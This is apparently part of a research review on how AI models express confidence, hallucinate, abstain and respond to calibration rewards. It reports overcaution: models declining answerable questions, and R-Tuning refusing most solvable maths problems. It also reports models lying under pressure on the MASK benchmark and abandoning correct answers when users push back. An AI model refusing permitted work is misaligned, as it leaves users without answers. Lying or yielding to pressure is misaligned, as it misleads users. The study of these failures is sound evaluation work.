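One experiment replaced the description, the reasoning or the answer with a different version, left the rest alone, and compared the probabilities the model gave to each confidence score from 0 to 10 before and after the change. The table shows how often the two sets of probabilities were nearly the same, as a range across four mathematical benchmarks.

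| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the picture | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Training made confidence less sensitive to all three. Some of this stability could be justified, since two different answers may both be wrong and deserve the same low confidence. But the small effect of changing the description is surprising, because the training was designed to tie visual confidence to what the model sees.

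The researchers also hid growing portions of the model's written work before asking for its confidence. Confidence fell modestly until three-quarters of the text was hidden, then rose again when all of it was hidden. In a third experiment, they looked for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", which appeared in 22.5% of the original model's responses and 57.2% of the trained model's. Confidence was not systematically lower just after such a phrase than just before it. In one example, a model expressed doubt six times, reached a wrong answer and rated its confidence 9 out of 10. But the trained model's confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 49% of cases, compared with 78.5% for the original, so on this measure training did not make confidence less responsive.

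Yang, Han and colleagues turn these experiments into a trajectory-grounding score, where the trajectory is everything the model writes before giving its confidence. One form, TGS-self, is the average confidence with the trajectory visible minus the average with it hidden. The other, TGS-pair, compares a correct trajectory with one that has a single error planted in the description, reasoning or answer. Both range from −1 to 1, and a higher score is supposed to mean that confidence depends more on the trajectory.

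| | ECE | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| 4B, VL-Calibration | 0.116 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| 8B, before training | 0.402 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| 8B, VL-Calibration | 0.081 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

These averages cover ten benchmarks. ECE improves greatly with training, while both trajectory scores fall.

TGS-self is a poor measure of how much a model's confidence depends on its written reasoning. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. With its reasoning hidden, it gives 60% confidence for every answer. With its reasoning visible, it gives 100% for the right answers and 0% for the wrong ones. Its average confidence is 60% both times, so its TGS-self is zero, even though its confidence in each answer depends entirely on the reasoning. Any model that is well calibrated both with and without its reasoning will score close to zero, so a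 fall towards zero after calibration training is weak evidence that the model has stopped using its reasoning to set its confidence.

TGS-pair avoids this problem because one version is known to be worse. But on average the models were only five to eight points more confident in the correct versions, and they responded least to false descriptions. Some of this small gap is reasonable, because the planted reasoning errors left the right answer in place, and a model judging only the answer had no need to lower its confidence. The result also varies with the model that writes the correct versions. In six comparisons across three writer models and two sizes of Qwen3-VL, VL-Calibration scored above the original model only once.

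The two sets of findings can both be true. VL-Calibration's AUROC of about 0.76 means that its trained models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones to a useful degree. Yang, Han and colleagues suggest that a model could learn how often it succeeds on questions of a given difficulty and report that rate as its confidence, without checking the particular answer. This would work well on ordinary benchmarks but fail on questions that look easy and aren't, such as how many legs a dog has in an image edited to give it a fifth.

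*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* found that a model's confidence can also shift while its answer stays the same. To find out whether a model has misread a picture, an evaluator needs to vary the picture as well as collect the model's confidence ratings.

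## Telling ignorance from settled error by asking again

An evaluator can vary a question's wording and its accompanying picture, or repeat the question unchanged. If the model's wrong answers differ between attempts, it was probably guessing. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, the error is settled, and for practical purposes works like a false belief.

### Two models and ten wordings

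Suppose Models N and P each score 40% on a test of 100 four-option questions. Model N consistently answers 20 questions correctly and guesses on the other 80, getting about 20 of them right. Model P consistently answers 40 correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other 60. The evaluator writes ten versions of every question and runs the whole test ten times. Both models score about 40% each time.

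The individual answers look quite different. These are the two models' answers to one question whose right answer is A:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model N | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Model P | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Model N gives the same answer every time only on the 20 questions it knows, so about half of its right answers in any one run are lucky guesses. Model P repeats all 100 of its answers, including 60 wrong ones. A pure guesser would choose the same option ten times in a row on only about one question in 262,000.

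The evaluator can tell P's settled errors from its knowledge only by using the answer key. A user without one can discover that N is guessing by asking the same question several times and seeing the answers change. This doesn't reveal P's errors, because its false answers are as consistent as its true ones.

### Prompt multiplicity

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, use the term prompt multiplicity for cases where different versions of a prompt give similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. They define ambiguity as the share of questions on which at least two versions produce different answers. Self-consistency applies to a single question, and is the probability that two randomly chosen versions produce the same answer. If *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the shares of versions that produce each answer, then

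self-consistency = *f*₁² + *f*₂² + …

For the question above, this is 0.26 for Model N and 1 for Model P. Ganesh and colleagues count a question as consistent if it reaches 0.8. With ten versions, a nine-to-one split passes (0.82) and an eight-to-two split fails (0.68). They class consistent right answers as "prompt-agnostic factuality", consistent wrong ones as "prompt-agnostic errors", and everything else as randomness. Randomness includes answers that happen to be right in the benchmark's standard wording, since another wording might have produced a wrong one.

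They tested 16 open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The models are all old now, and none has more than 30 billion parameters. The table gives the range across models for the three benchmarks they analysed most closely.

| Benchmark | What changed | Versions | Accuracy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Order of the example questions shown first | 50 | 20–39% | 14–23% |
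| Wiki-FACTOR (facts from Wikipedia) | Wording, by automatic paraphrase | 10 | 30–53% | 37–48% |
| Med-HALT (medical questions) | Order of the answer options | 20 | 28–40% | 31–70% |

On Med-HALT, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both had an accuracy of about 35%, which barely varied between versions of the questions. But the Llama 2 model changed its answer on 61% of the questions, and the Llama 3 model on only 31%. On a question about a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy, regardless of the order of the options. Its base version switched between answers.

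Ambiguity covers all questions whose answers change with the prompt, even when some of those answers are right, so it isn't the share of errors that depend on the prompt. Ganesh and colleagues find that most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent and only a small fraction random, while Med-HALT had far more randomness. They put typical accuracy on these two benchmarks at 25–30%, but models answered only 15–20% of questions both correctly and consistently, so roughly a third of the right answers depended on the prompt.

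The TruthfulQA result is expected, since the questions were written around popular misconceptions. The comparison with Med-HALT is imperfect because the researchers changed different things. Shuffling the examples leaves the question unchanged, while shuffling the options will change the answer of any model that tends to pick, say, the third one. Ambiguity also depends on the number of versions. A model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time would still change at least once on 64% of questions over 20 versions, and on 92% over 50. TruthfulQA's low ambiguity is therefore more impressive, since it had the most versions, but ambiguity figures from different benchmarks aren't comparable. Self-consistency, by contrast, would be about 0.9 for that model with either number of versions.

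Ganesh and colleagues also examined four methods that try to detect hallucinations from signs of uncertainty. On each of the three benchmarks, they compared each method's average scores for right and wrong answers, then for consistent and inconsistent ones. The scores differed significantly by consistency in 11 of 12 tests and by correctness in six. They conclude that such methods detect consistency and not correctness, though they accept that averaging may hide some predictive power. That conclusion is too strong, given the six tests where scores differed by correctness. But none of the four methods separated right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, where most errors were settled ones.

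### The same questions every day

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked by hand the answers to 22 questions on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of the five criteria was consistency, which meant giving materially the same answer over time and to different wordings of a question.

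Full Fact found reliable answers to many of the questions and clear inconsistency in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. This count is hard to turn into a rate because five chatbots and 22 questions make 110 combinations, each with up to 70 daily answers. A chatbot that gives one inconsistent answer in ten weeks is much more dependable than one that changes its answer every other day.

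TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and gives examples. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several of them gave the correct answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of people who had arrived in small boats in the first half of the year. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, without also removing the arrivals on 1 August.

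Gemini's isolated wrong answer came from a slip in a mostly sensible calculation rather than a guess. Answers that change from day to day can also reflect a model update or different search results, so they are weaker evidence of ignorance than answers that change within a controlled test.

When Ganesh and colleagues gave their models passages retrieved from Wikipedia, more answers became consistently right, but many settled errors turned into inconsistent answers because different wordings of a question retrieved different documents. Without retrieval, one model regularly gave 1992 as the year a bar owner retired. With retrieval, it was right more often, but it gave the correct year, 1989, only when the wording retrieved the right document, and its self-consistency on the question fell from 0.82 to 0.45.

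The staff would learn more from daily questioning if they also asked each question ten times on the same day. If Sunday's ten answers agree and Monday's ten agree on something else, the sources or the model probably changed overnight. If Sunday's answers disagree with one another, the cause lies in the model or in how it searches. The chatbots' tone doesn't help identify the cause. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, told reporters that right answers and outdated ones came in the same confident tone, according to TRT Haber.

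Researchers at Washington State University did repeat questions without changing anything. According to HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026), they asked ChatGPT whether each of more than 700 scientific claims was true or false, using the identical prompt ten times. It was right about 80% of the time. The researchers reduced this to 60% to allow for lucky guesses:

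(0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

This correction assumes that ChatGPT knew 60% of the answers and tossed a coin for the rest. If it had instead known 80% and held settled false beliefs about the other 20%, there would have been no lucky guesses to correct for. The repeated answers can help decide between these accounts. If ChatGPT had tossed a coin on 40% of the 700 claims, about 69 of them would have split evenly, with five "true" and five "false" answers. The lead researcher, Mesut Cicek, mentions "several cases" of such a split. The phrase is vague, but if it means a dozen or so, many of the errors were more consistent than coin tosses and the correction removed too much.

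### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model may also get a question right in one setting and wrong in another. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) separate errors caused by ignorance, where the model doesn't have the right answer, from errors made despite knowledge, where it can produce the right answer in another setting. They then ask whether a model can make errors of the second kind with high certainty.

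To test for knowledge, the researchers ask the model a plainly worded trivia question six times and credit it with knowing the answer if it is right every time. The model answers once by always choosing its most probable next token, and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 1, the model chooses tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and lower values favour the most probable one.

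The researchers then ask the same question in a different setting. In one version, the user writes like a child who wants help with a school project. In the other, a student called Bob is taking a hard general knowledge test and only needs to pass. If the model now answers wrongly, they measure its certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token. They set the threshold between certain and uncertain at the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

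Between 10% and 40% of the errors despite knowledge were above that threshold, depending on the model and measure. Training a model as an assistant seemed to make these errors more confident. In the child setting, about 20% of Mistral 7B's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the assistant version's had a probability of at least 0.9. All the models were open, with at most 27 billion parameters, and the percentages exclude errors from ignorance and from settled false beliefs, so they don't estimate how common confident error is overall.

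Simhi and colleagues took all the questions that produced one of these confident errors in either setting and counted how many did so in both. When they measured certainty by token probability, the overlap was between 18% and 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for randomly chosen errors. The confident errors were therefore not pure noise, but most still occurred in only one setting, so they weren't settled errors like Model P's either. The researchers also tried several ways of filtering out such errors by certainty, and checking whether several samples agreed let more of them through than the other methods did.

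The knowledge test can overstate what a model knows. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose a model is split 70% to 30% between the right answer and a wrong one, each a single token long. The sampled answers will then be right 84% of the time, and all five will be right 43% of the time. This model would often be classed as knowing the answer, and its later mistake would count as an error despite knowledge, even though it was uncertain from the start. A stricter test would sample at a temperature of 1 and use several wordings of the question.

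The test can also miss knowledge, because an answer had to match the key exactly and a synonym counted as a failure. For the same reason, a right answer in the second setting can be counted as an error. Simhi and colleagues removed synonyms, missing answers and near matches, which eliminated between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors. They preferred losing some real errors to including false ones, which is reasonable when the aim is to prove that confident errors of this kind exist.

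### Contradicting a belief under pressure

A model may also drop a right answer because the user objects to it. *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a University College London and UNESCO study of climate questions. Nearly half of the questions got different answers from the same model in different languages. In a separate experiment, 15 models judged common climate misconceptions while a user argued with them. Their accuracy fell by 30–35% after several rounds, and the first "I don't think that's right" was usually enough to change an answer.

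Repeating a question by asking "Are you sure?" also tests the model's tendency to agree with users. If the model changes its answer, it may have been guessing or it may be deferring to the user. Rewording the question neutrally avoids this confusion.

MASK, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, deliberately separates ignorance from settled error. It first establishes what a model answers without pressure, then checks whether the model contradicts that answer under pressure. According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, the evaluator asks a direct question three times, such as whether visitors can see living woolly mammoths at San Diego Zoo. If the three answers agree, the evaluator asks two related questions once each. The model counts as having a belief only if all five answers are consistent. A model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions would pass about one time in 16, assuming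 that each related question has only one answer consistent with the first three.

The model then receives a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false, such as instructions to promote a misleading story or a half-written draft that already contains falsehoods. A second model compares the resulting statement with the belief. Accuracy here means the belief matches the facts, and honesty means the statement matches the belief. A model that repeats a misconception it believes is inaccurate but honest.

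*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and that the leading models of the time often lied under pressure. More knowledge would not fix this failure, because the model already gives the right answer when asked neutrally. The test is adversarial in the sense used here because the researchers wrote its prompts against seven 2024 models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rate of lying is higher than ordinary users would see.

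"Lying" also covers a wide range of behaviour. About a fifth of the 500 questions in the private set ask the model to continue a draft, and another eighth ask for disinformation outright. A user who requests a false article isn't deceived by getting one, although its readers may be. In 27% of the questions, the evaluator skips the belief test because the prompt supplies the facts.

The table shows how each kind of failure would look to an evaluator who asks a neutral question several times and then changes the setting.

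| Failure | Neutral question, repeated | Changed setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant guess | Answers vary | Answers vary |
| Settled error | Same wrong answer | Same wrong answer |
| Error despite knowledge | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| Lie under pressure | Consistent answer, usually right | Statement that contradicts it |

The cases in the last two rows can look identical, and only the prompt suggests which one applies. Simhi and colleagues' test with Bob falls between them. The prompt describes Bob as the weaker student and contains deliberate spelling mistakes, so a model might answer wrongly because it is playing a weak student. The child setting gives the model no such reason to answer wrongly, but confident errors appeared there too.

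### Steady answers without a belief behind them

A model can answer consistently and know nothing about the question. In Ganesh and colleagues' experiments, Bloom 7.1B judged whether claims were true or false in 50 versions of the prompt. It changed its answer on only 0.6% of the claims, and its accuracy was 50.03%. It most likely gave nearly every claim the same verdict. Under the researchers' categories, about half of its answers would count as consistent knowledge and half as consistent error. Asking about the opposite of each claim, as MASK's related questions can, would expose this lack of knowledge.

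An educated guess can also stay the same when the question is repeated. Some Med-HALT questions refer to images that the benchmark doesn't include. One asks for the diagnosis of a girl with a rash that the model can't see, and the right answer is Stevens–Johnson syndrome. Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently chose a form of hand, foot and mouth disease. Ganesh and colleagues suggest it did so because that disease is more common in children. This is a sensible guess without the image. Repetition alone can't show whether the model treated its answer as a guess, but a stated confidence figure might have.

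The temperature setting can also make a guess look settled. At a temperature of zero, a model that only slightly prefers one of four options will choose it every time, so repeating the question adds no information. At a temperature of 1, its answers will vary. Rewording the question may change the model's answer even at zero, but a mild change may not. Ganesh and colleagues always took the model's highest-scoring option, so some of the consistent errors they found could reflect slight preferences that the changes didn't reverse. Published results therefore need to state the temperature.

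Higher temperatures only help if the evaluator repeats the question often enough. Five repetitions are plenty to detect a model that guesses at random among four options, because it would give five identical answers on only one question in 256. A model that gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time is harder to tell from one with a settled belief. It would repeat that answer five times in a row 33% of the time, ten times in a row 11% of the time and 20 times in a row about 1% of the time.

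Every repetition adds to the cost. Ganesh and colleagues estimate that their experiments took 1,000 to 1,500 hours on graphics processors, with models that are small by current standards. An evaluator who only wants to sort errors into guesses and settled mistakes can save money by repeating just the questions the model got wrong, but this won't reveal which right answers were lucky guesses.

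## Experiments that change the scoring or the training reward

A developer can also prevent errors by having a model answer a question twice and respond "I don't know" if the answers disagree. This catches many guesses but discards some right answers, so a developer judged on accuracy has a reason not to use it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a different scoring rule would remove that reason.

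### The open-rubric experiment

The experiment tested four commercial models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice, and its baseline score is the average for the two answers. For the mitigation, the same model then received the question with both answers and judged whether they agreed. If they did, the first answer stood; otherwise, the response became "I don't know". GPT-4.1 graded the results.

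In one condition, the prompt contained only the question. In the other, called the open rubric, the prompt also stated the credit for abstaining, which was 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. These rewards correspond to error penalties *L* of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Answers given without a rubric can't depend on the penalty, so the researchers collected them once and rescored them at each value.

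Each cell below gives the average score per question without the mitigation, then with it.

| | Unstated, *L* = 0 | Unstated, *L* = 1 | Stated, *L* = 0 | Stated, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
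| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the mitigation lowered for all four models. Subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, which for Gemini fell from 28% to 9%. Per 100 questions, Gemini gave ten fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones, which raises its score if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.53. For the other three models, the break-even penalty is between about 0.2 and 0.4.

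With the scoring stated, the mitigation helped at every penalty, including 3 and 9. The second column shows that it also helped at a penalty of 1 with the scoring unstated, so the penalty alone was enough to favour it in that case. Under the open rubric at *L* = 0, models were told to make their best guess, which made abstaining pointless, so the researchers had each model pick the better of its two answers instead. Gemini's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 comes from that choice. This result shows that a developer could generate two answers and use them differently depending on the instructions.

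The baseline scores give more direct evidence that telling models how they will be scored changes their behaviour. At a penalty of 1, stating the scoring rule raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 without any mitigation, about as much as the mitigation achieved without the rule. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. In all but one case, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

The models still didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the mitigation, so always abstaining would have done better. At a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%, and a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence, but a model could get the same result by judging its chances well and failing to apply the threshold. Asking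 for a confidence figure with each answer would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Telling a cautious model to guess

Kalai and colleagues also ran two smaller OpenAI models, with the scoring unstated and with an instruction to make their best guess.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring unstated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring unstated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
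| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The instruction reversed the models' accuracy ranking, and the difference between them was statistically significant in both conditions. GPT-5-mini knew at least as much as o4-mini but had scored lower because it declined more questions.

This rerun could tell Models G and H apart. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions and got about six more right. It was therefore right on only about 9% of the questions it would otherwise have declined, so it is much more like Model H, whose refusals were nearly all justified. Claude Opus 4.5 had also declined some questions it would have got right, since its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess.

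### What the design leaves open

The experiment tests which scoring rules would favour an existing mitigation. It can't show whether laboratories would adopt the mitigation if leaderboards changed their scoring, or whether training a model against the new scores would make it more cautious.

The models ran at their default settings, with no adjustment for cost. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the published code, the queries cost about $950 for Grok 4 and $154 for Claude Opus 4.5. The models may have done very different amounts of reasoning, so their scores are a poor basis for ranking them. The guide also lists the OpenAI model as GPT-5.2, but the article lists it as GPT-5.

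Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in an explanation that partly blames benchmarks for hallucination. The questions and code are public, so others can check the results.

### Changing the reward for abstention

Training experiments can test some of what the open-rubric experiment leaves unresolved, because researchers can change only the reward. The experiments described here use open models with seven or eight billion parameters, much smaller than leading commercial models.

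Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared two rewards. Both give 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The binary reward also gives −1 for an abstention, while the three-way reward gives 0.

Their training algorithm has the model write a group of responses to each question, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a group of eight contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. Under the binary reward, all eight receive −1, so the model doesn't learn to abstain rather than answer wrongly. Under the three-way reward, the average is −0.75, so the abstentions are above average and become more likely. If five responses are right, one is wrong and two are abstentions, the average is 0.5 and the abstentions become less likely. In general, training with the three-way reward makes abstaining more likely when wrong answers in a group outnumber right ones,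 which matches the 50% threshold for a penalty of 1.

Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions supplied with retrieved documents. The second column gives the chance of being right above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
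|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (binary) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 (three-way) | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstention rose with each increase in its reward and almost disappeared under the binary reward, which is strong evidence that the reward shapes behaviour. Compared with the binary reward, the three-way reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and halved the errors. Averaged over CRAG and three other question sets, accuracy fell by 7.8 points and errors fell from 47.7% to 18.8%.

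Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gives the best net score. This is unsurprising, since the net score values right answers, wrong answers and abstentions the same way that training reward does. With a penalty of 3 per error, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score highest, at 3 points per 100 questions. The model trained with a reward of 0 would score about −2, and the one trained with −0.5 would score −23.

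Two of their tests are adversarial or close to it. One used CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, which is similar to the filtering described earlier. Both models would have had an accuracy near zero on these questions, but the one trained with the binary reward gave wrong answers to nearly all of them, while the one trained with the three-way reward gave wrong answers to 15.5% and abstained on the rest.

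The other test used questions such as "Which is larger, A or B?", which may tempt a model to pick one of the answers offered. After training, errors fell from 39.8% to 16.5% and accuracy rose from about 50% to 69%. Judging by the percentages, the test had only about 103 questions. The comparison also omits the binary reward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding abstention differently.

Teaching a model to refuse can also sharply reduce its accuracy. For comparison, Wei and colleagues tried an older method, R-Tuning. They sampled 256 responses to each training question, labelled the question "I don't know" if all were wrong, and trained the model to reproduce the labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model refused 91.3% of the time and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model trained with the three-way reward scored 84.6%.

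### Rewarding accurate confidence

The three-way reward treats every wrong answer alike, however sure the model was. RLCR, the method that served as a baseline for VL-Calibration, also rewards accurate confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, define its reward as

*z* − (*c* − *z*)²,

where the first term is the point for a right answer and the second is the Brier penalty on the model's stated confidence. A reward for correctness alone would give Models A and B the same average, 0.25. Under RLCR, A averages 0.06 and B averages −0.43.

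Damani and colleagues prove that the model does best by giving its most likely answer with honest confidence, so this reward avoids the flaw in VL-Calibration's. That would not hold if a logarithmic confidence penalty replaced the squared one. An honest model with a 30% chance of being right would then average a reward of −0.31, and it would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, for a reward of 0.

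Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but a third of the questions lacked one of the two needed paragraphs and another third lacked both, so the text often left the answer uncertain. The baseline was trained with the same algorithm but rewarded only for correctness.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE on six other tests |
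|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.9 points and nearly eliminated the calibration error. The model trained for correctness alone had an AUROC of 0.50 and a Brier score of 0.37. A model that is right 63% of the time would get the same scores if it reported 100% confidence on every answer, which would make it a more accurate version of Model B.

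On the six other tests, accuracy barely changed but the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, which is the clearest sign that rewarding correctness alone harms calibration. On HotpotQA, the ECE fell under the same training, mostly because the model got more questions right.

The comparison favours RLCR somewhat, because the baseline model was never trained to state its confidence. The researchers got a confidence figure from it by adding a sentence to the end of its response. Prompting the baseline to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip that analysis, its ECE was still just 0.09, so the reward affected calibration much more than the prompt did.

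A developer can also get much of the benefit without changing the original model's reward, by training a second model to predict whether the baseline's answers are right. The second model achieved an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tests, but this approach requires running two large models.

When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, RLCR's accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% for the baseline, and its ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26. One variant was first trained to imitate written analyses of uncertainty. It was even better calibrated, but its average accuracy on unrelated tests was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the baseline.

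The evidence on adversarial questions is indirect. SimpleQA is one of the six other tests, but the main results average it with tests such as GSM8K, whose questions weren't chosen to defeat a model. HotpotQA's irrelevant paragraphs are closely related to the question and could mislead a model, but they are a weaker challenge than text written to deceive it. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on unfamiliar tasks often remains high and that a trained model may still be very confident in several contradictory answers.

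RLCR also gives a model no reason to abstain. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, stated with 5% confidence, has a small positive expected reward, while "I don't know" earns 0 at best. The model should therefore keep guessing and report low confidence, as Model A does.

### Confidence and abstention with misleading pictures

Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOR*, combined a calibration reward with an abstention reward for models that answer questions about pictures. The total reward for a response is

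accuracy + calibration + 0.5 × abstention + 0.2 × grounding − 0.05 × length.

The calibration term is the same squared penalty as in RLCR, plus a bonus when ECE falls across a group of eight responses. The abstention term is 0.5 if the model abstains on a question that most of the group got wrong, and −0.3 if it abstains on one it could have answered. The grounding term compares the model's confidence in particular details, such as an object or a count, with evidence from the picture.

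When its confidence is below 50%, the trained model also enlarges the part of the picture it attended to most, answers again and abstains if its confidence is still low. This happened on 14.2% of prompts.

Ding and colleagues tested SAVOR on adversarial items, including POPE's adversarial portion and the edited pictures in HallusionBench. Their main baseline was the same training algorithm without the calibration reward. On POPE's adversarial questions, InternVL3-8B had an F1 score of 89.2 with the baseline and 91.1 with SAVOR. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model finds. ECE was 0.272 with the baseline and 0.085 with SAVOR.

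They then removed one part of the method at a time. The third column shows scores on MMHal-Bench, which rates open-ended answers from 0 to 6. The right response to many of its questions is "unknown".

| Part removed | POPE F1, all portions | MMHal-Bench score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 4.85 | 0.085 |
| Calibration reward | 91.8 | 4.82 | 0.268 |
| Abstention reward | 92.3 | 4.35 | 0.088 |
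| Second look | 90.5 | 4.62 | 0.085 |

The two rewards had separate effects. Removing the calibration reward more than tripled ECE and left the other scores almost unchanged, while removing the abstention reward lowered the MMHal-Bench score and hardly affected ECE. SAVOR's higher F1 seems to come from the second look. Without it, SAVOR's F1 was 90.5, slightly below the baseline's 90.9, so the new rewards may have slightly reduced accuracy.

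Some of the calibration figures don't fit the rest of the results. Half of POPE's adversarial questions have "yes" as the right answer, so an F1 of 89.2 means the baseline got at most about 12% wrong. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence could add no more than 0.12 to its ECE. More than half of the reported 0.272 would have to come from underconfidence, but Ding and colleagues describe this model as overconfident.

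HallusionBench presents a similar problem. SAVOR's accuracy there was 68.7%, so 31.3% of its answers were wrong. Even if the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence were all errors, dropping them would leave about 24% of the rest wrong, yet the reported figure is 9.4%. The calibration and accuracy measurements may cover different questions. The direction of the effect agrees with RLCR's results, but its size is doubtful.

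### Answers drawn from retrieved documents

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, apply a related reward to a model that answers from five retrieved Wikipedia passages:

- right answer: 1 − 0.5(1 − *c*)²
- wrong answer: −1 − 0.5*c*²
- abstention: 0.5(2*q* − 1)

Confidence *c* is the average probability of the answer's tokens. The model writes 32 responses to each training question, and *q* is the probability, estimated from the right and wrong answers among them, that it would get the question right less than half the time. With three right answers, nine wrong ones and 20 abstentions, *q* is about 0.95 and each abstention earns 0.45 points. If the right and wrong counts are swapped, each abstention loses 0.45 points. A wrong answer loses 1.45 points at 95% confidence and 1.03 at 25%.

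Zhang and colleagues compared this with a reward for correctness alone and with TruthRL's three-way reward. The table gives averages over three question sets, calculated from their published scores.

| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, correctness only | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthRL | 42% | 20% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B, CalibraRL | 36% | 14% | 50% |
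| Qwen2.5 7B, correctness only | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthRL | 38% | 23% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CalibraRL | 40% | 19% | 41% |

Compared with the correctness-only reward, CalibraRL lowered accuracy by 18 points on Llama and 15 on Qwen, a far larger drop than RLCR's on HotpotQA, but it also produced many fewer wrong answers. Compared with TruthRL, it produced more right answers and fewer wrong ones on Qwen. On Llama, it produced about six fewer of each per 100 questions, which leaves the net score unchanged and helps only users whose penalty for a wrong answer is above 1.

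Zhang and colleagues report that training reduced average ECE by 30.8%, from 0.35 to 0.24. This is weak evidence that the models became better at judging their answers, because attempted accuracy also rose, from 50% to 69% for Llama and from 52% to 65% for Qwen. Llama's ECE fell by only about seven points while its attempted accuracy rose by 19, so its average confidence may have increased.

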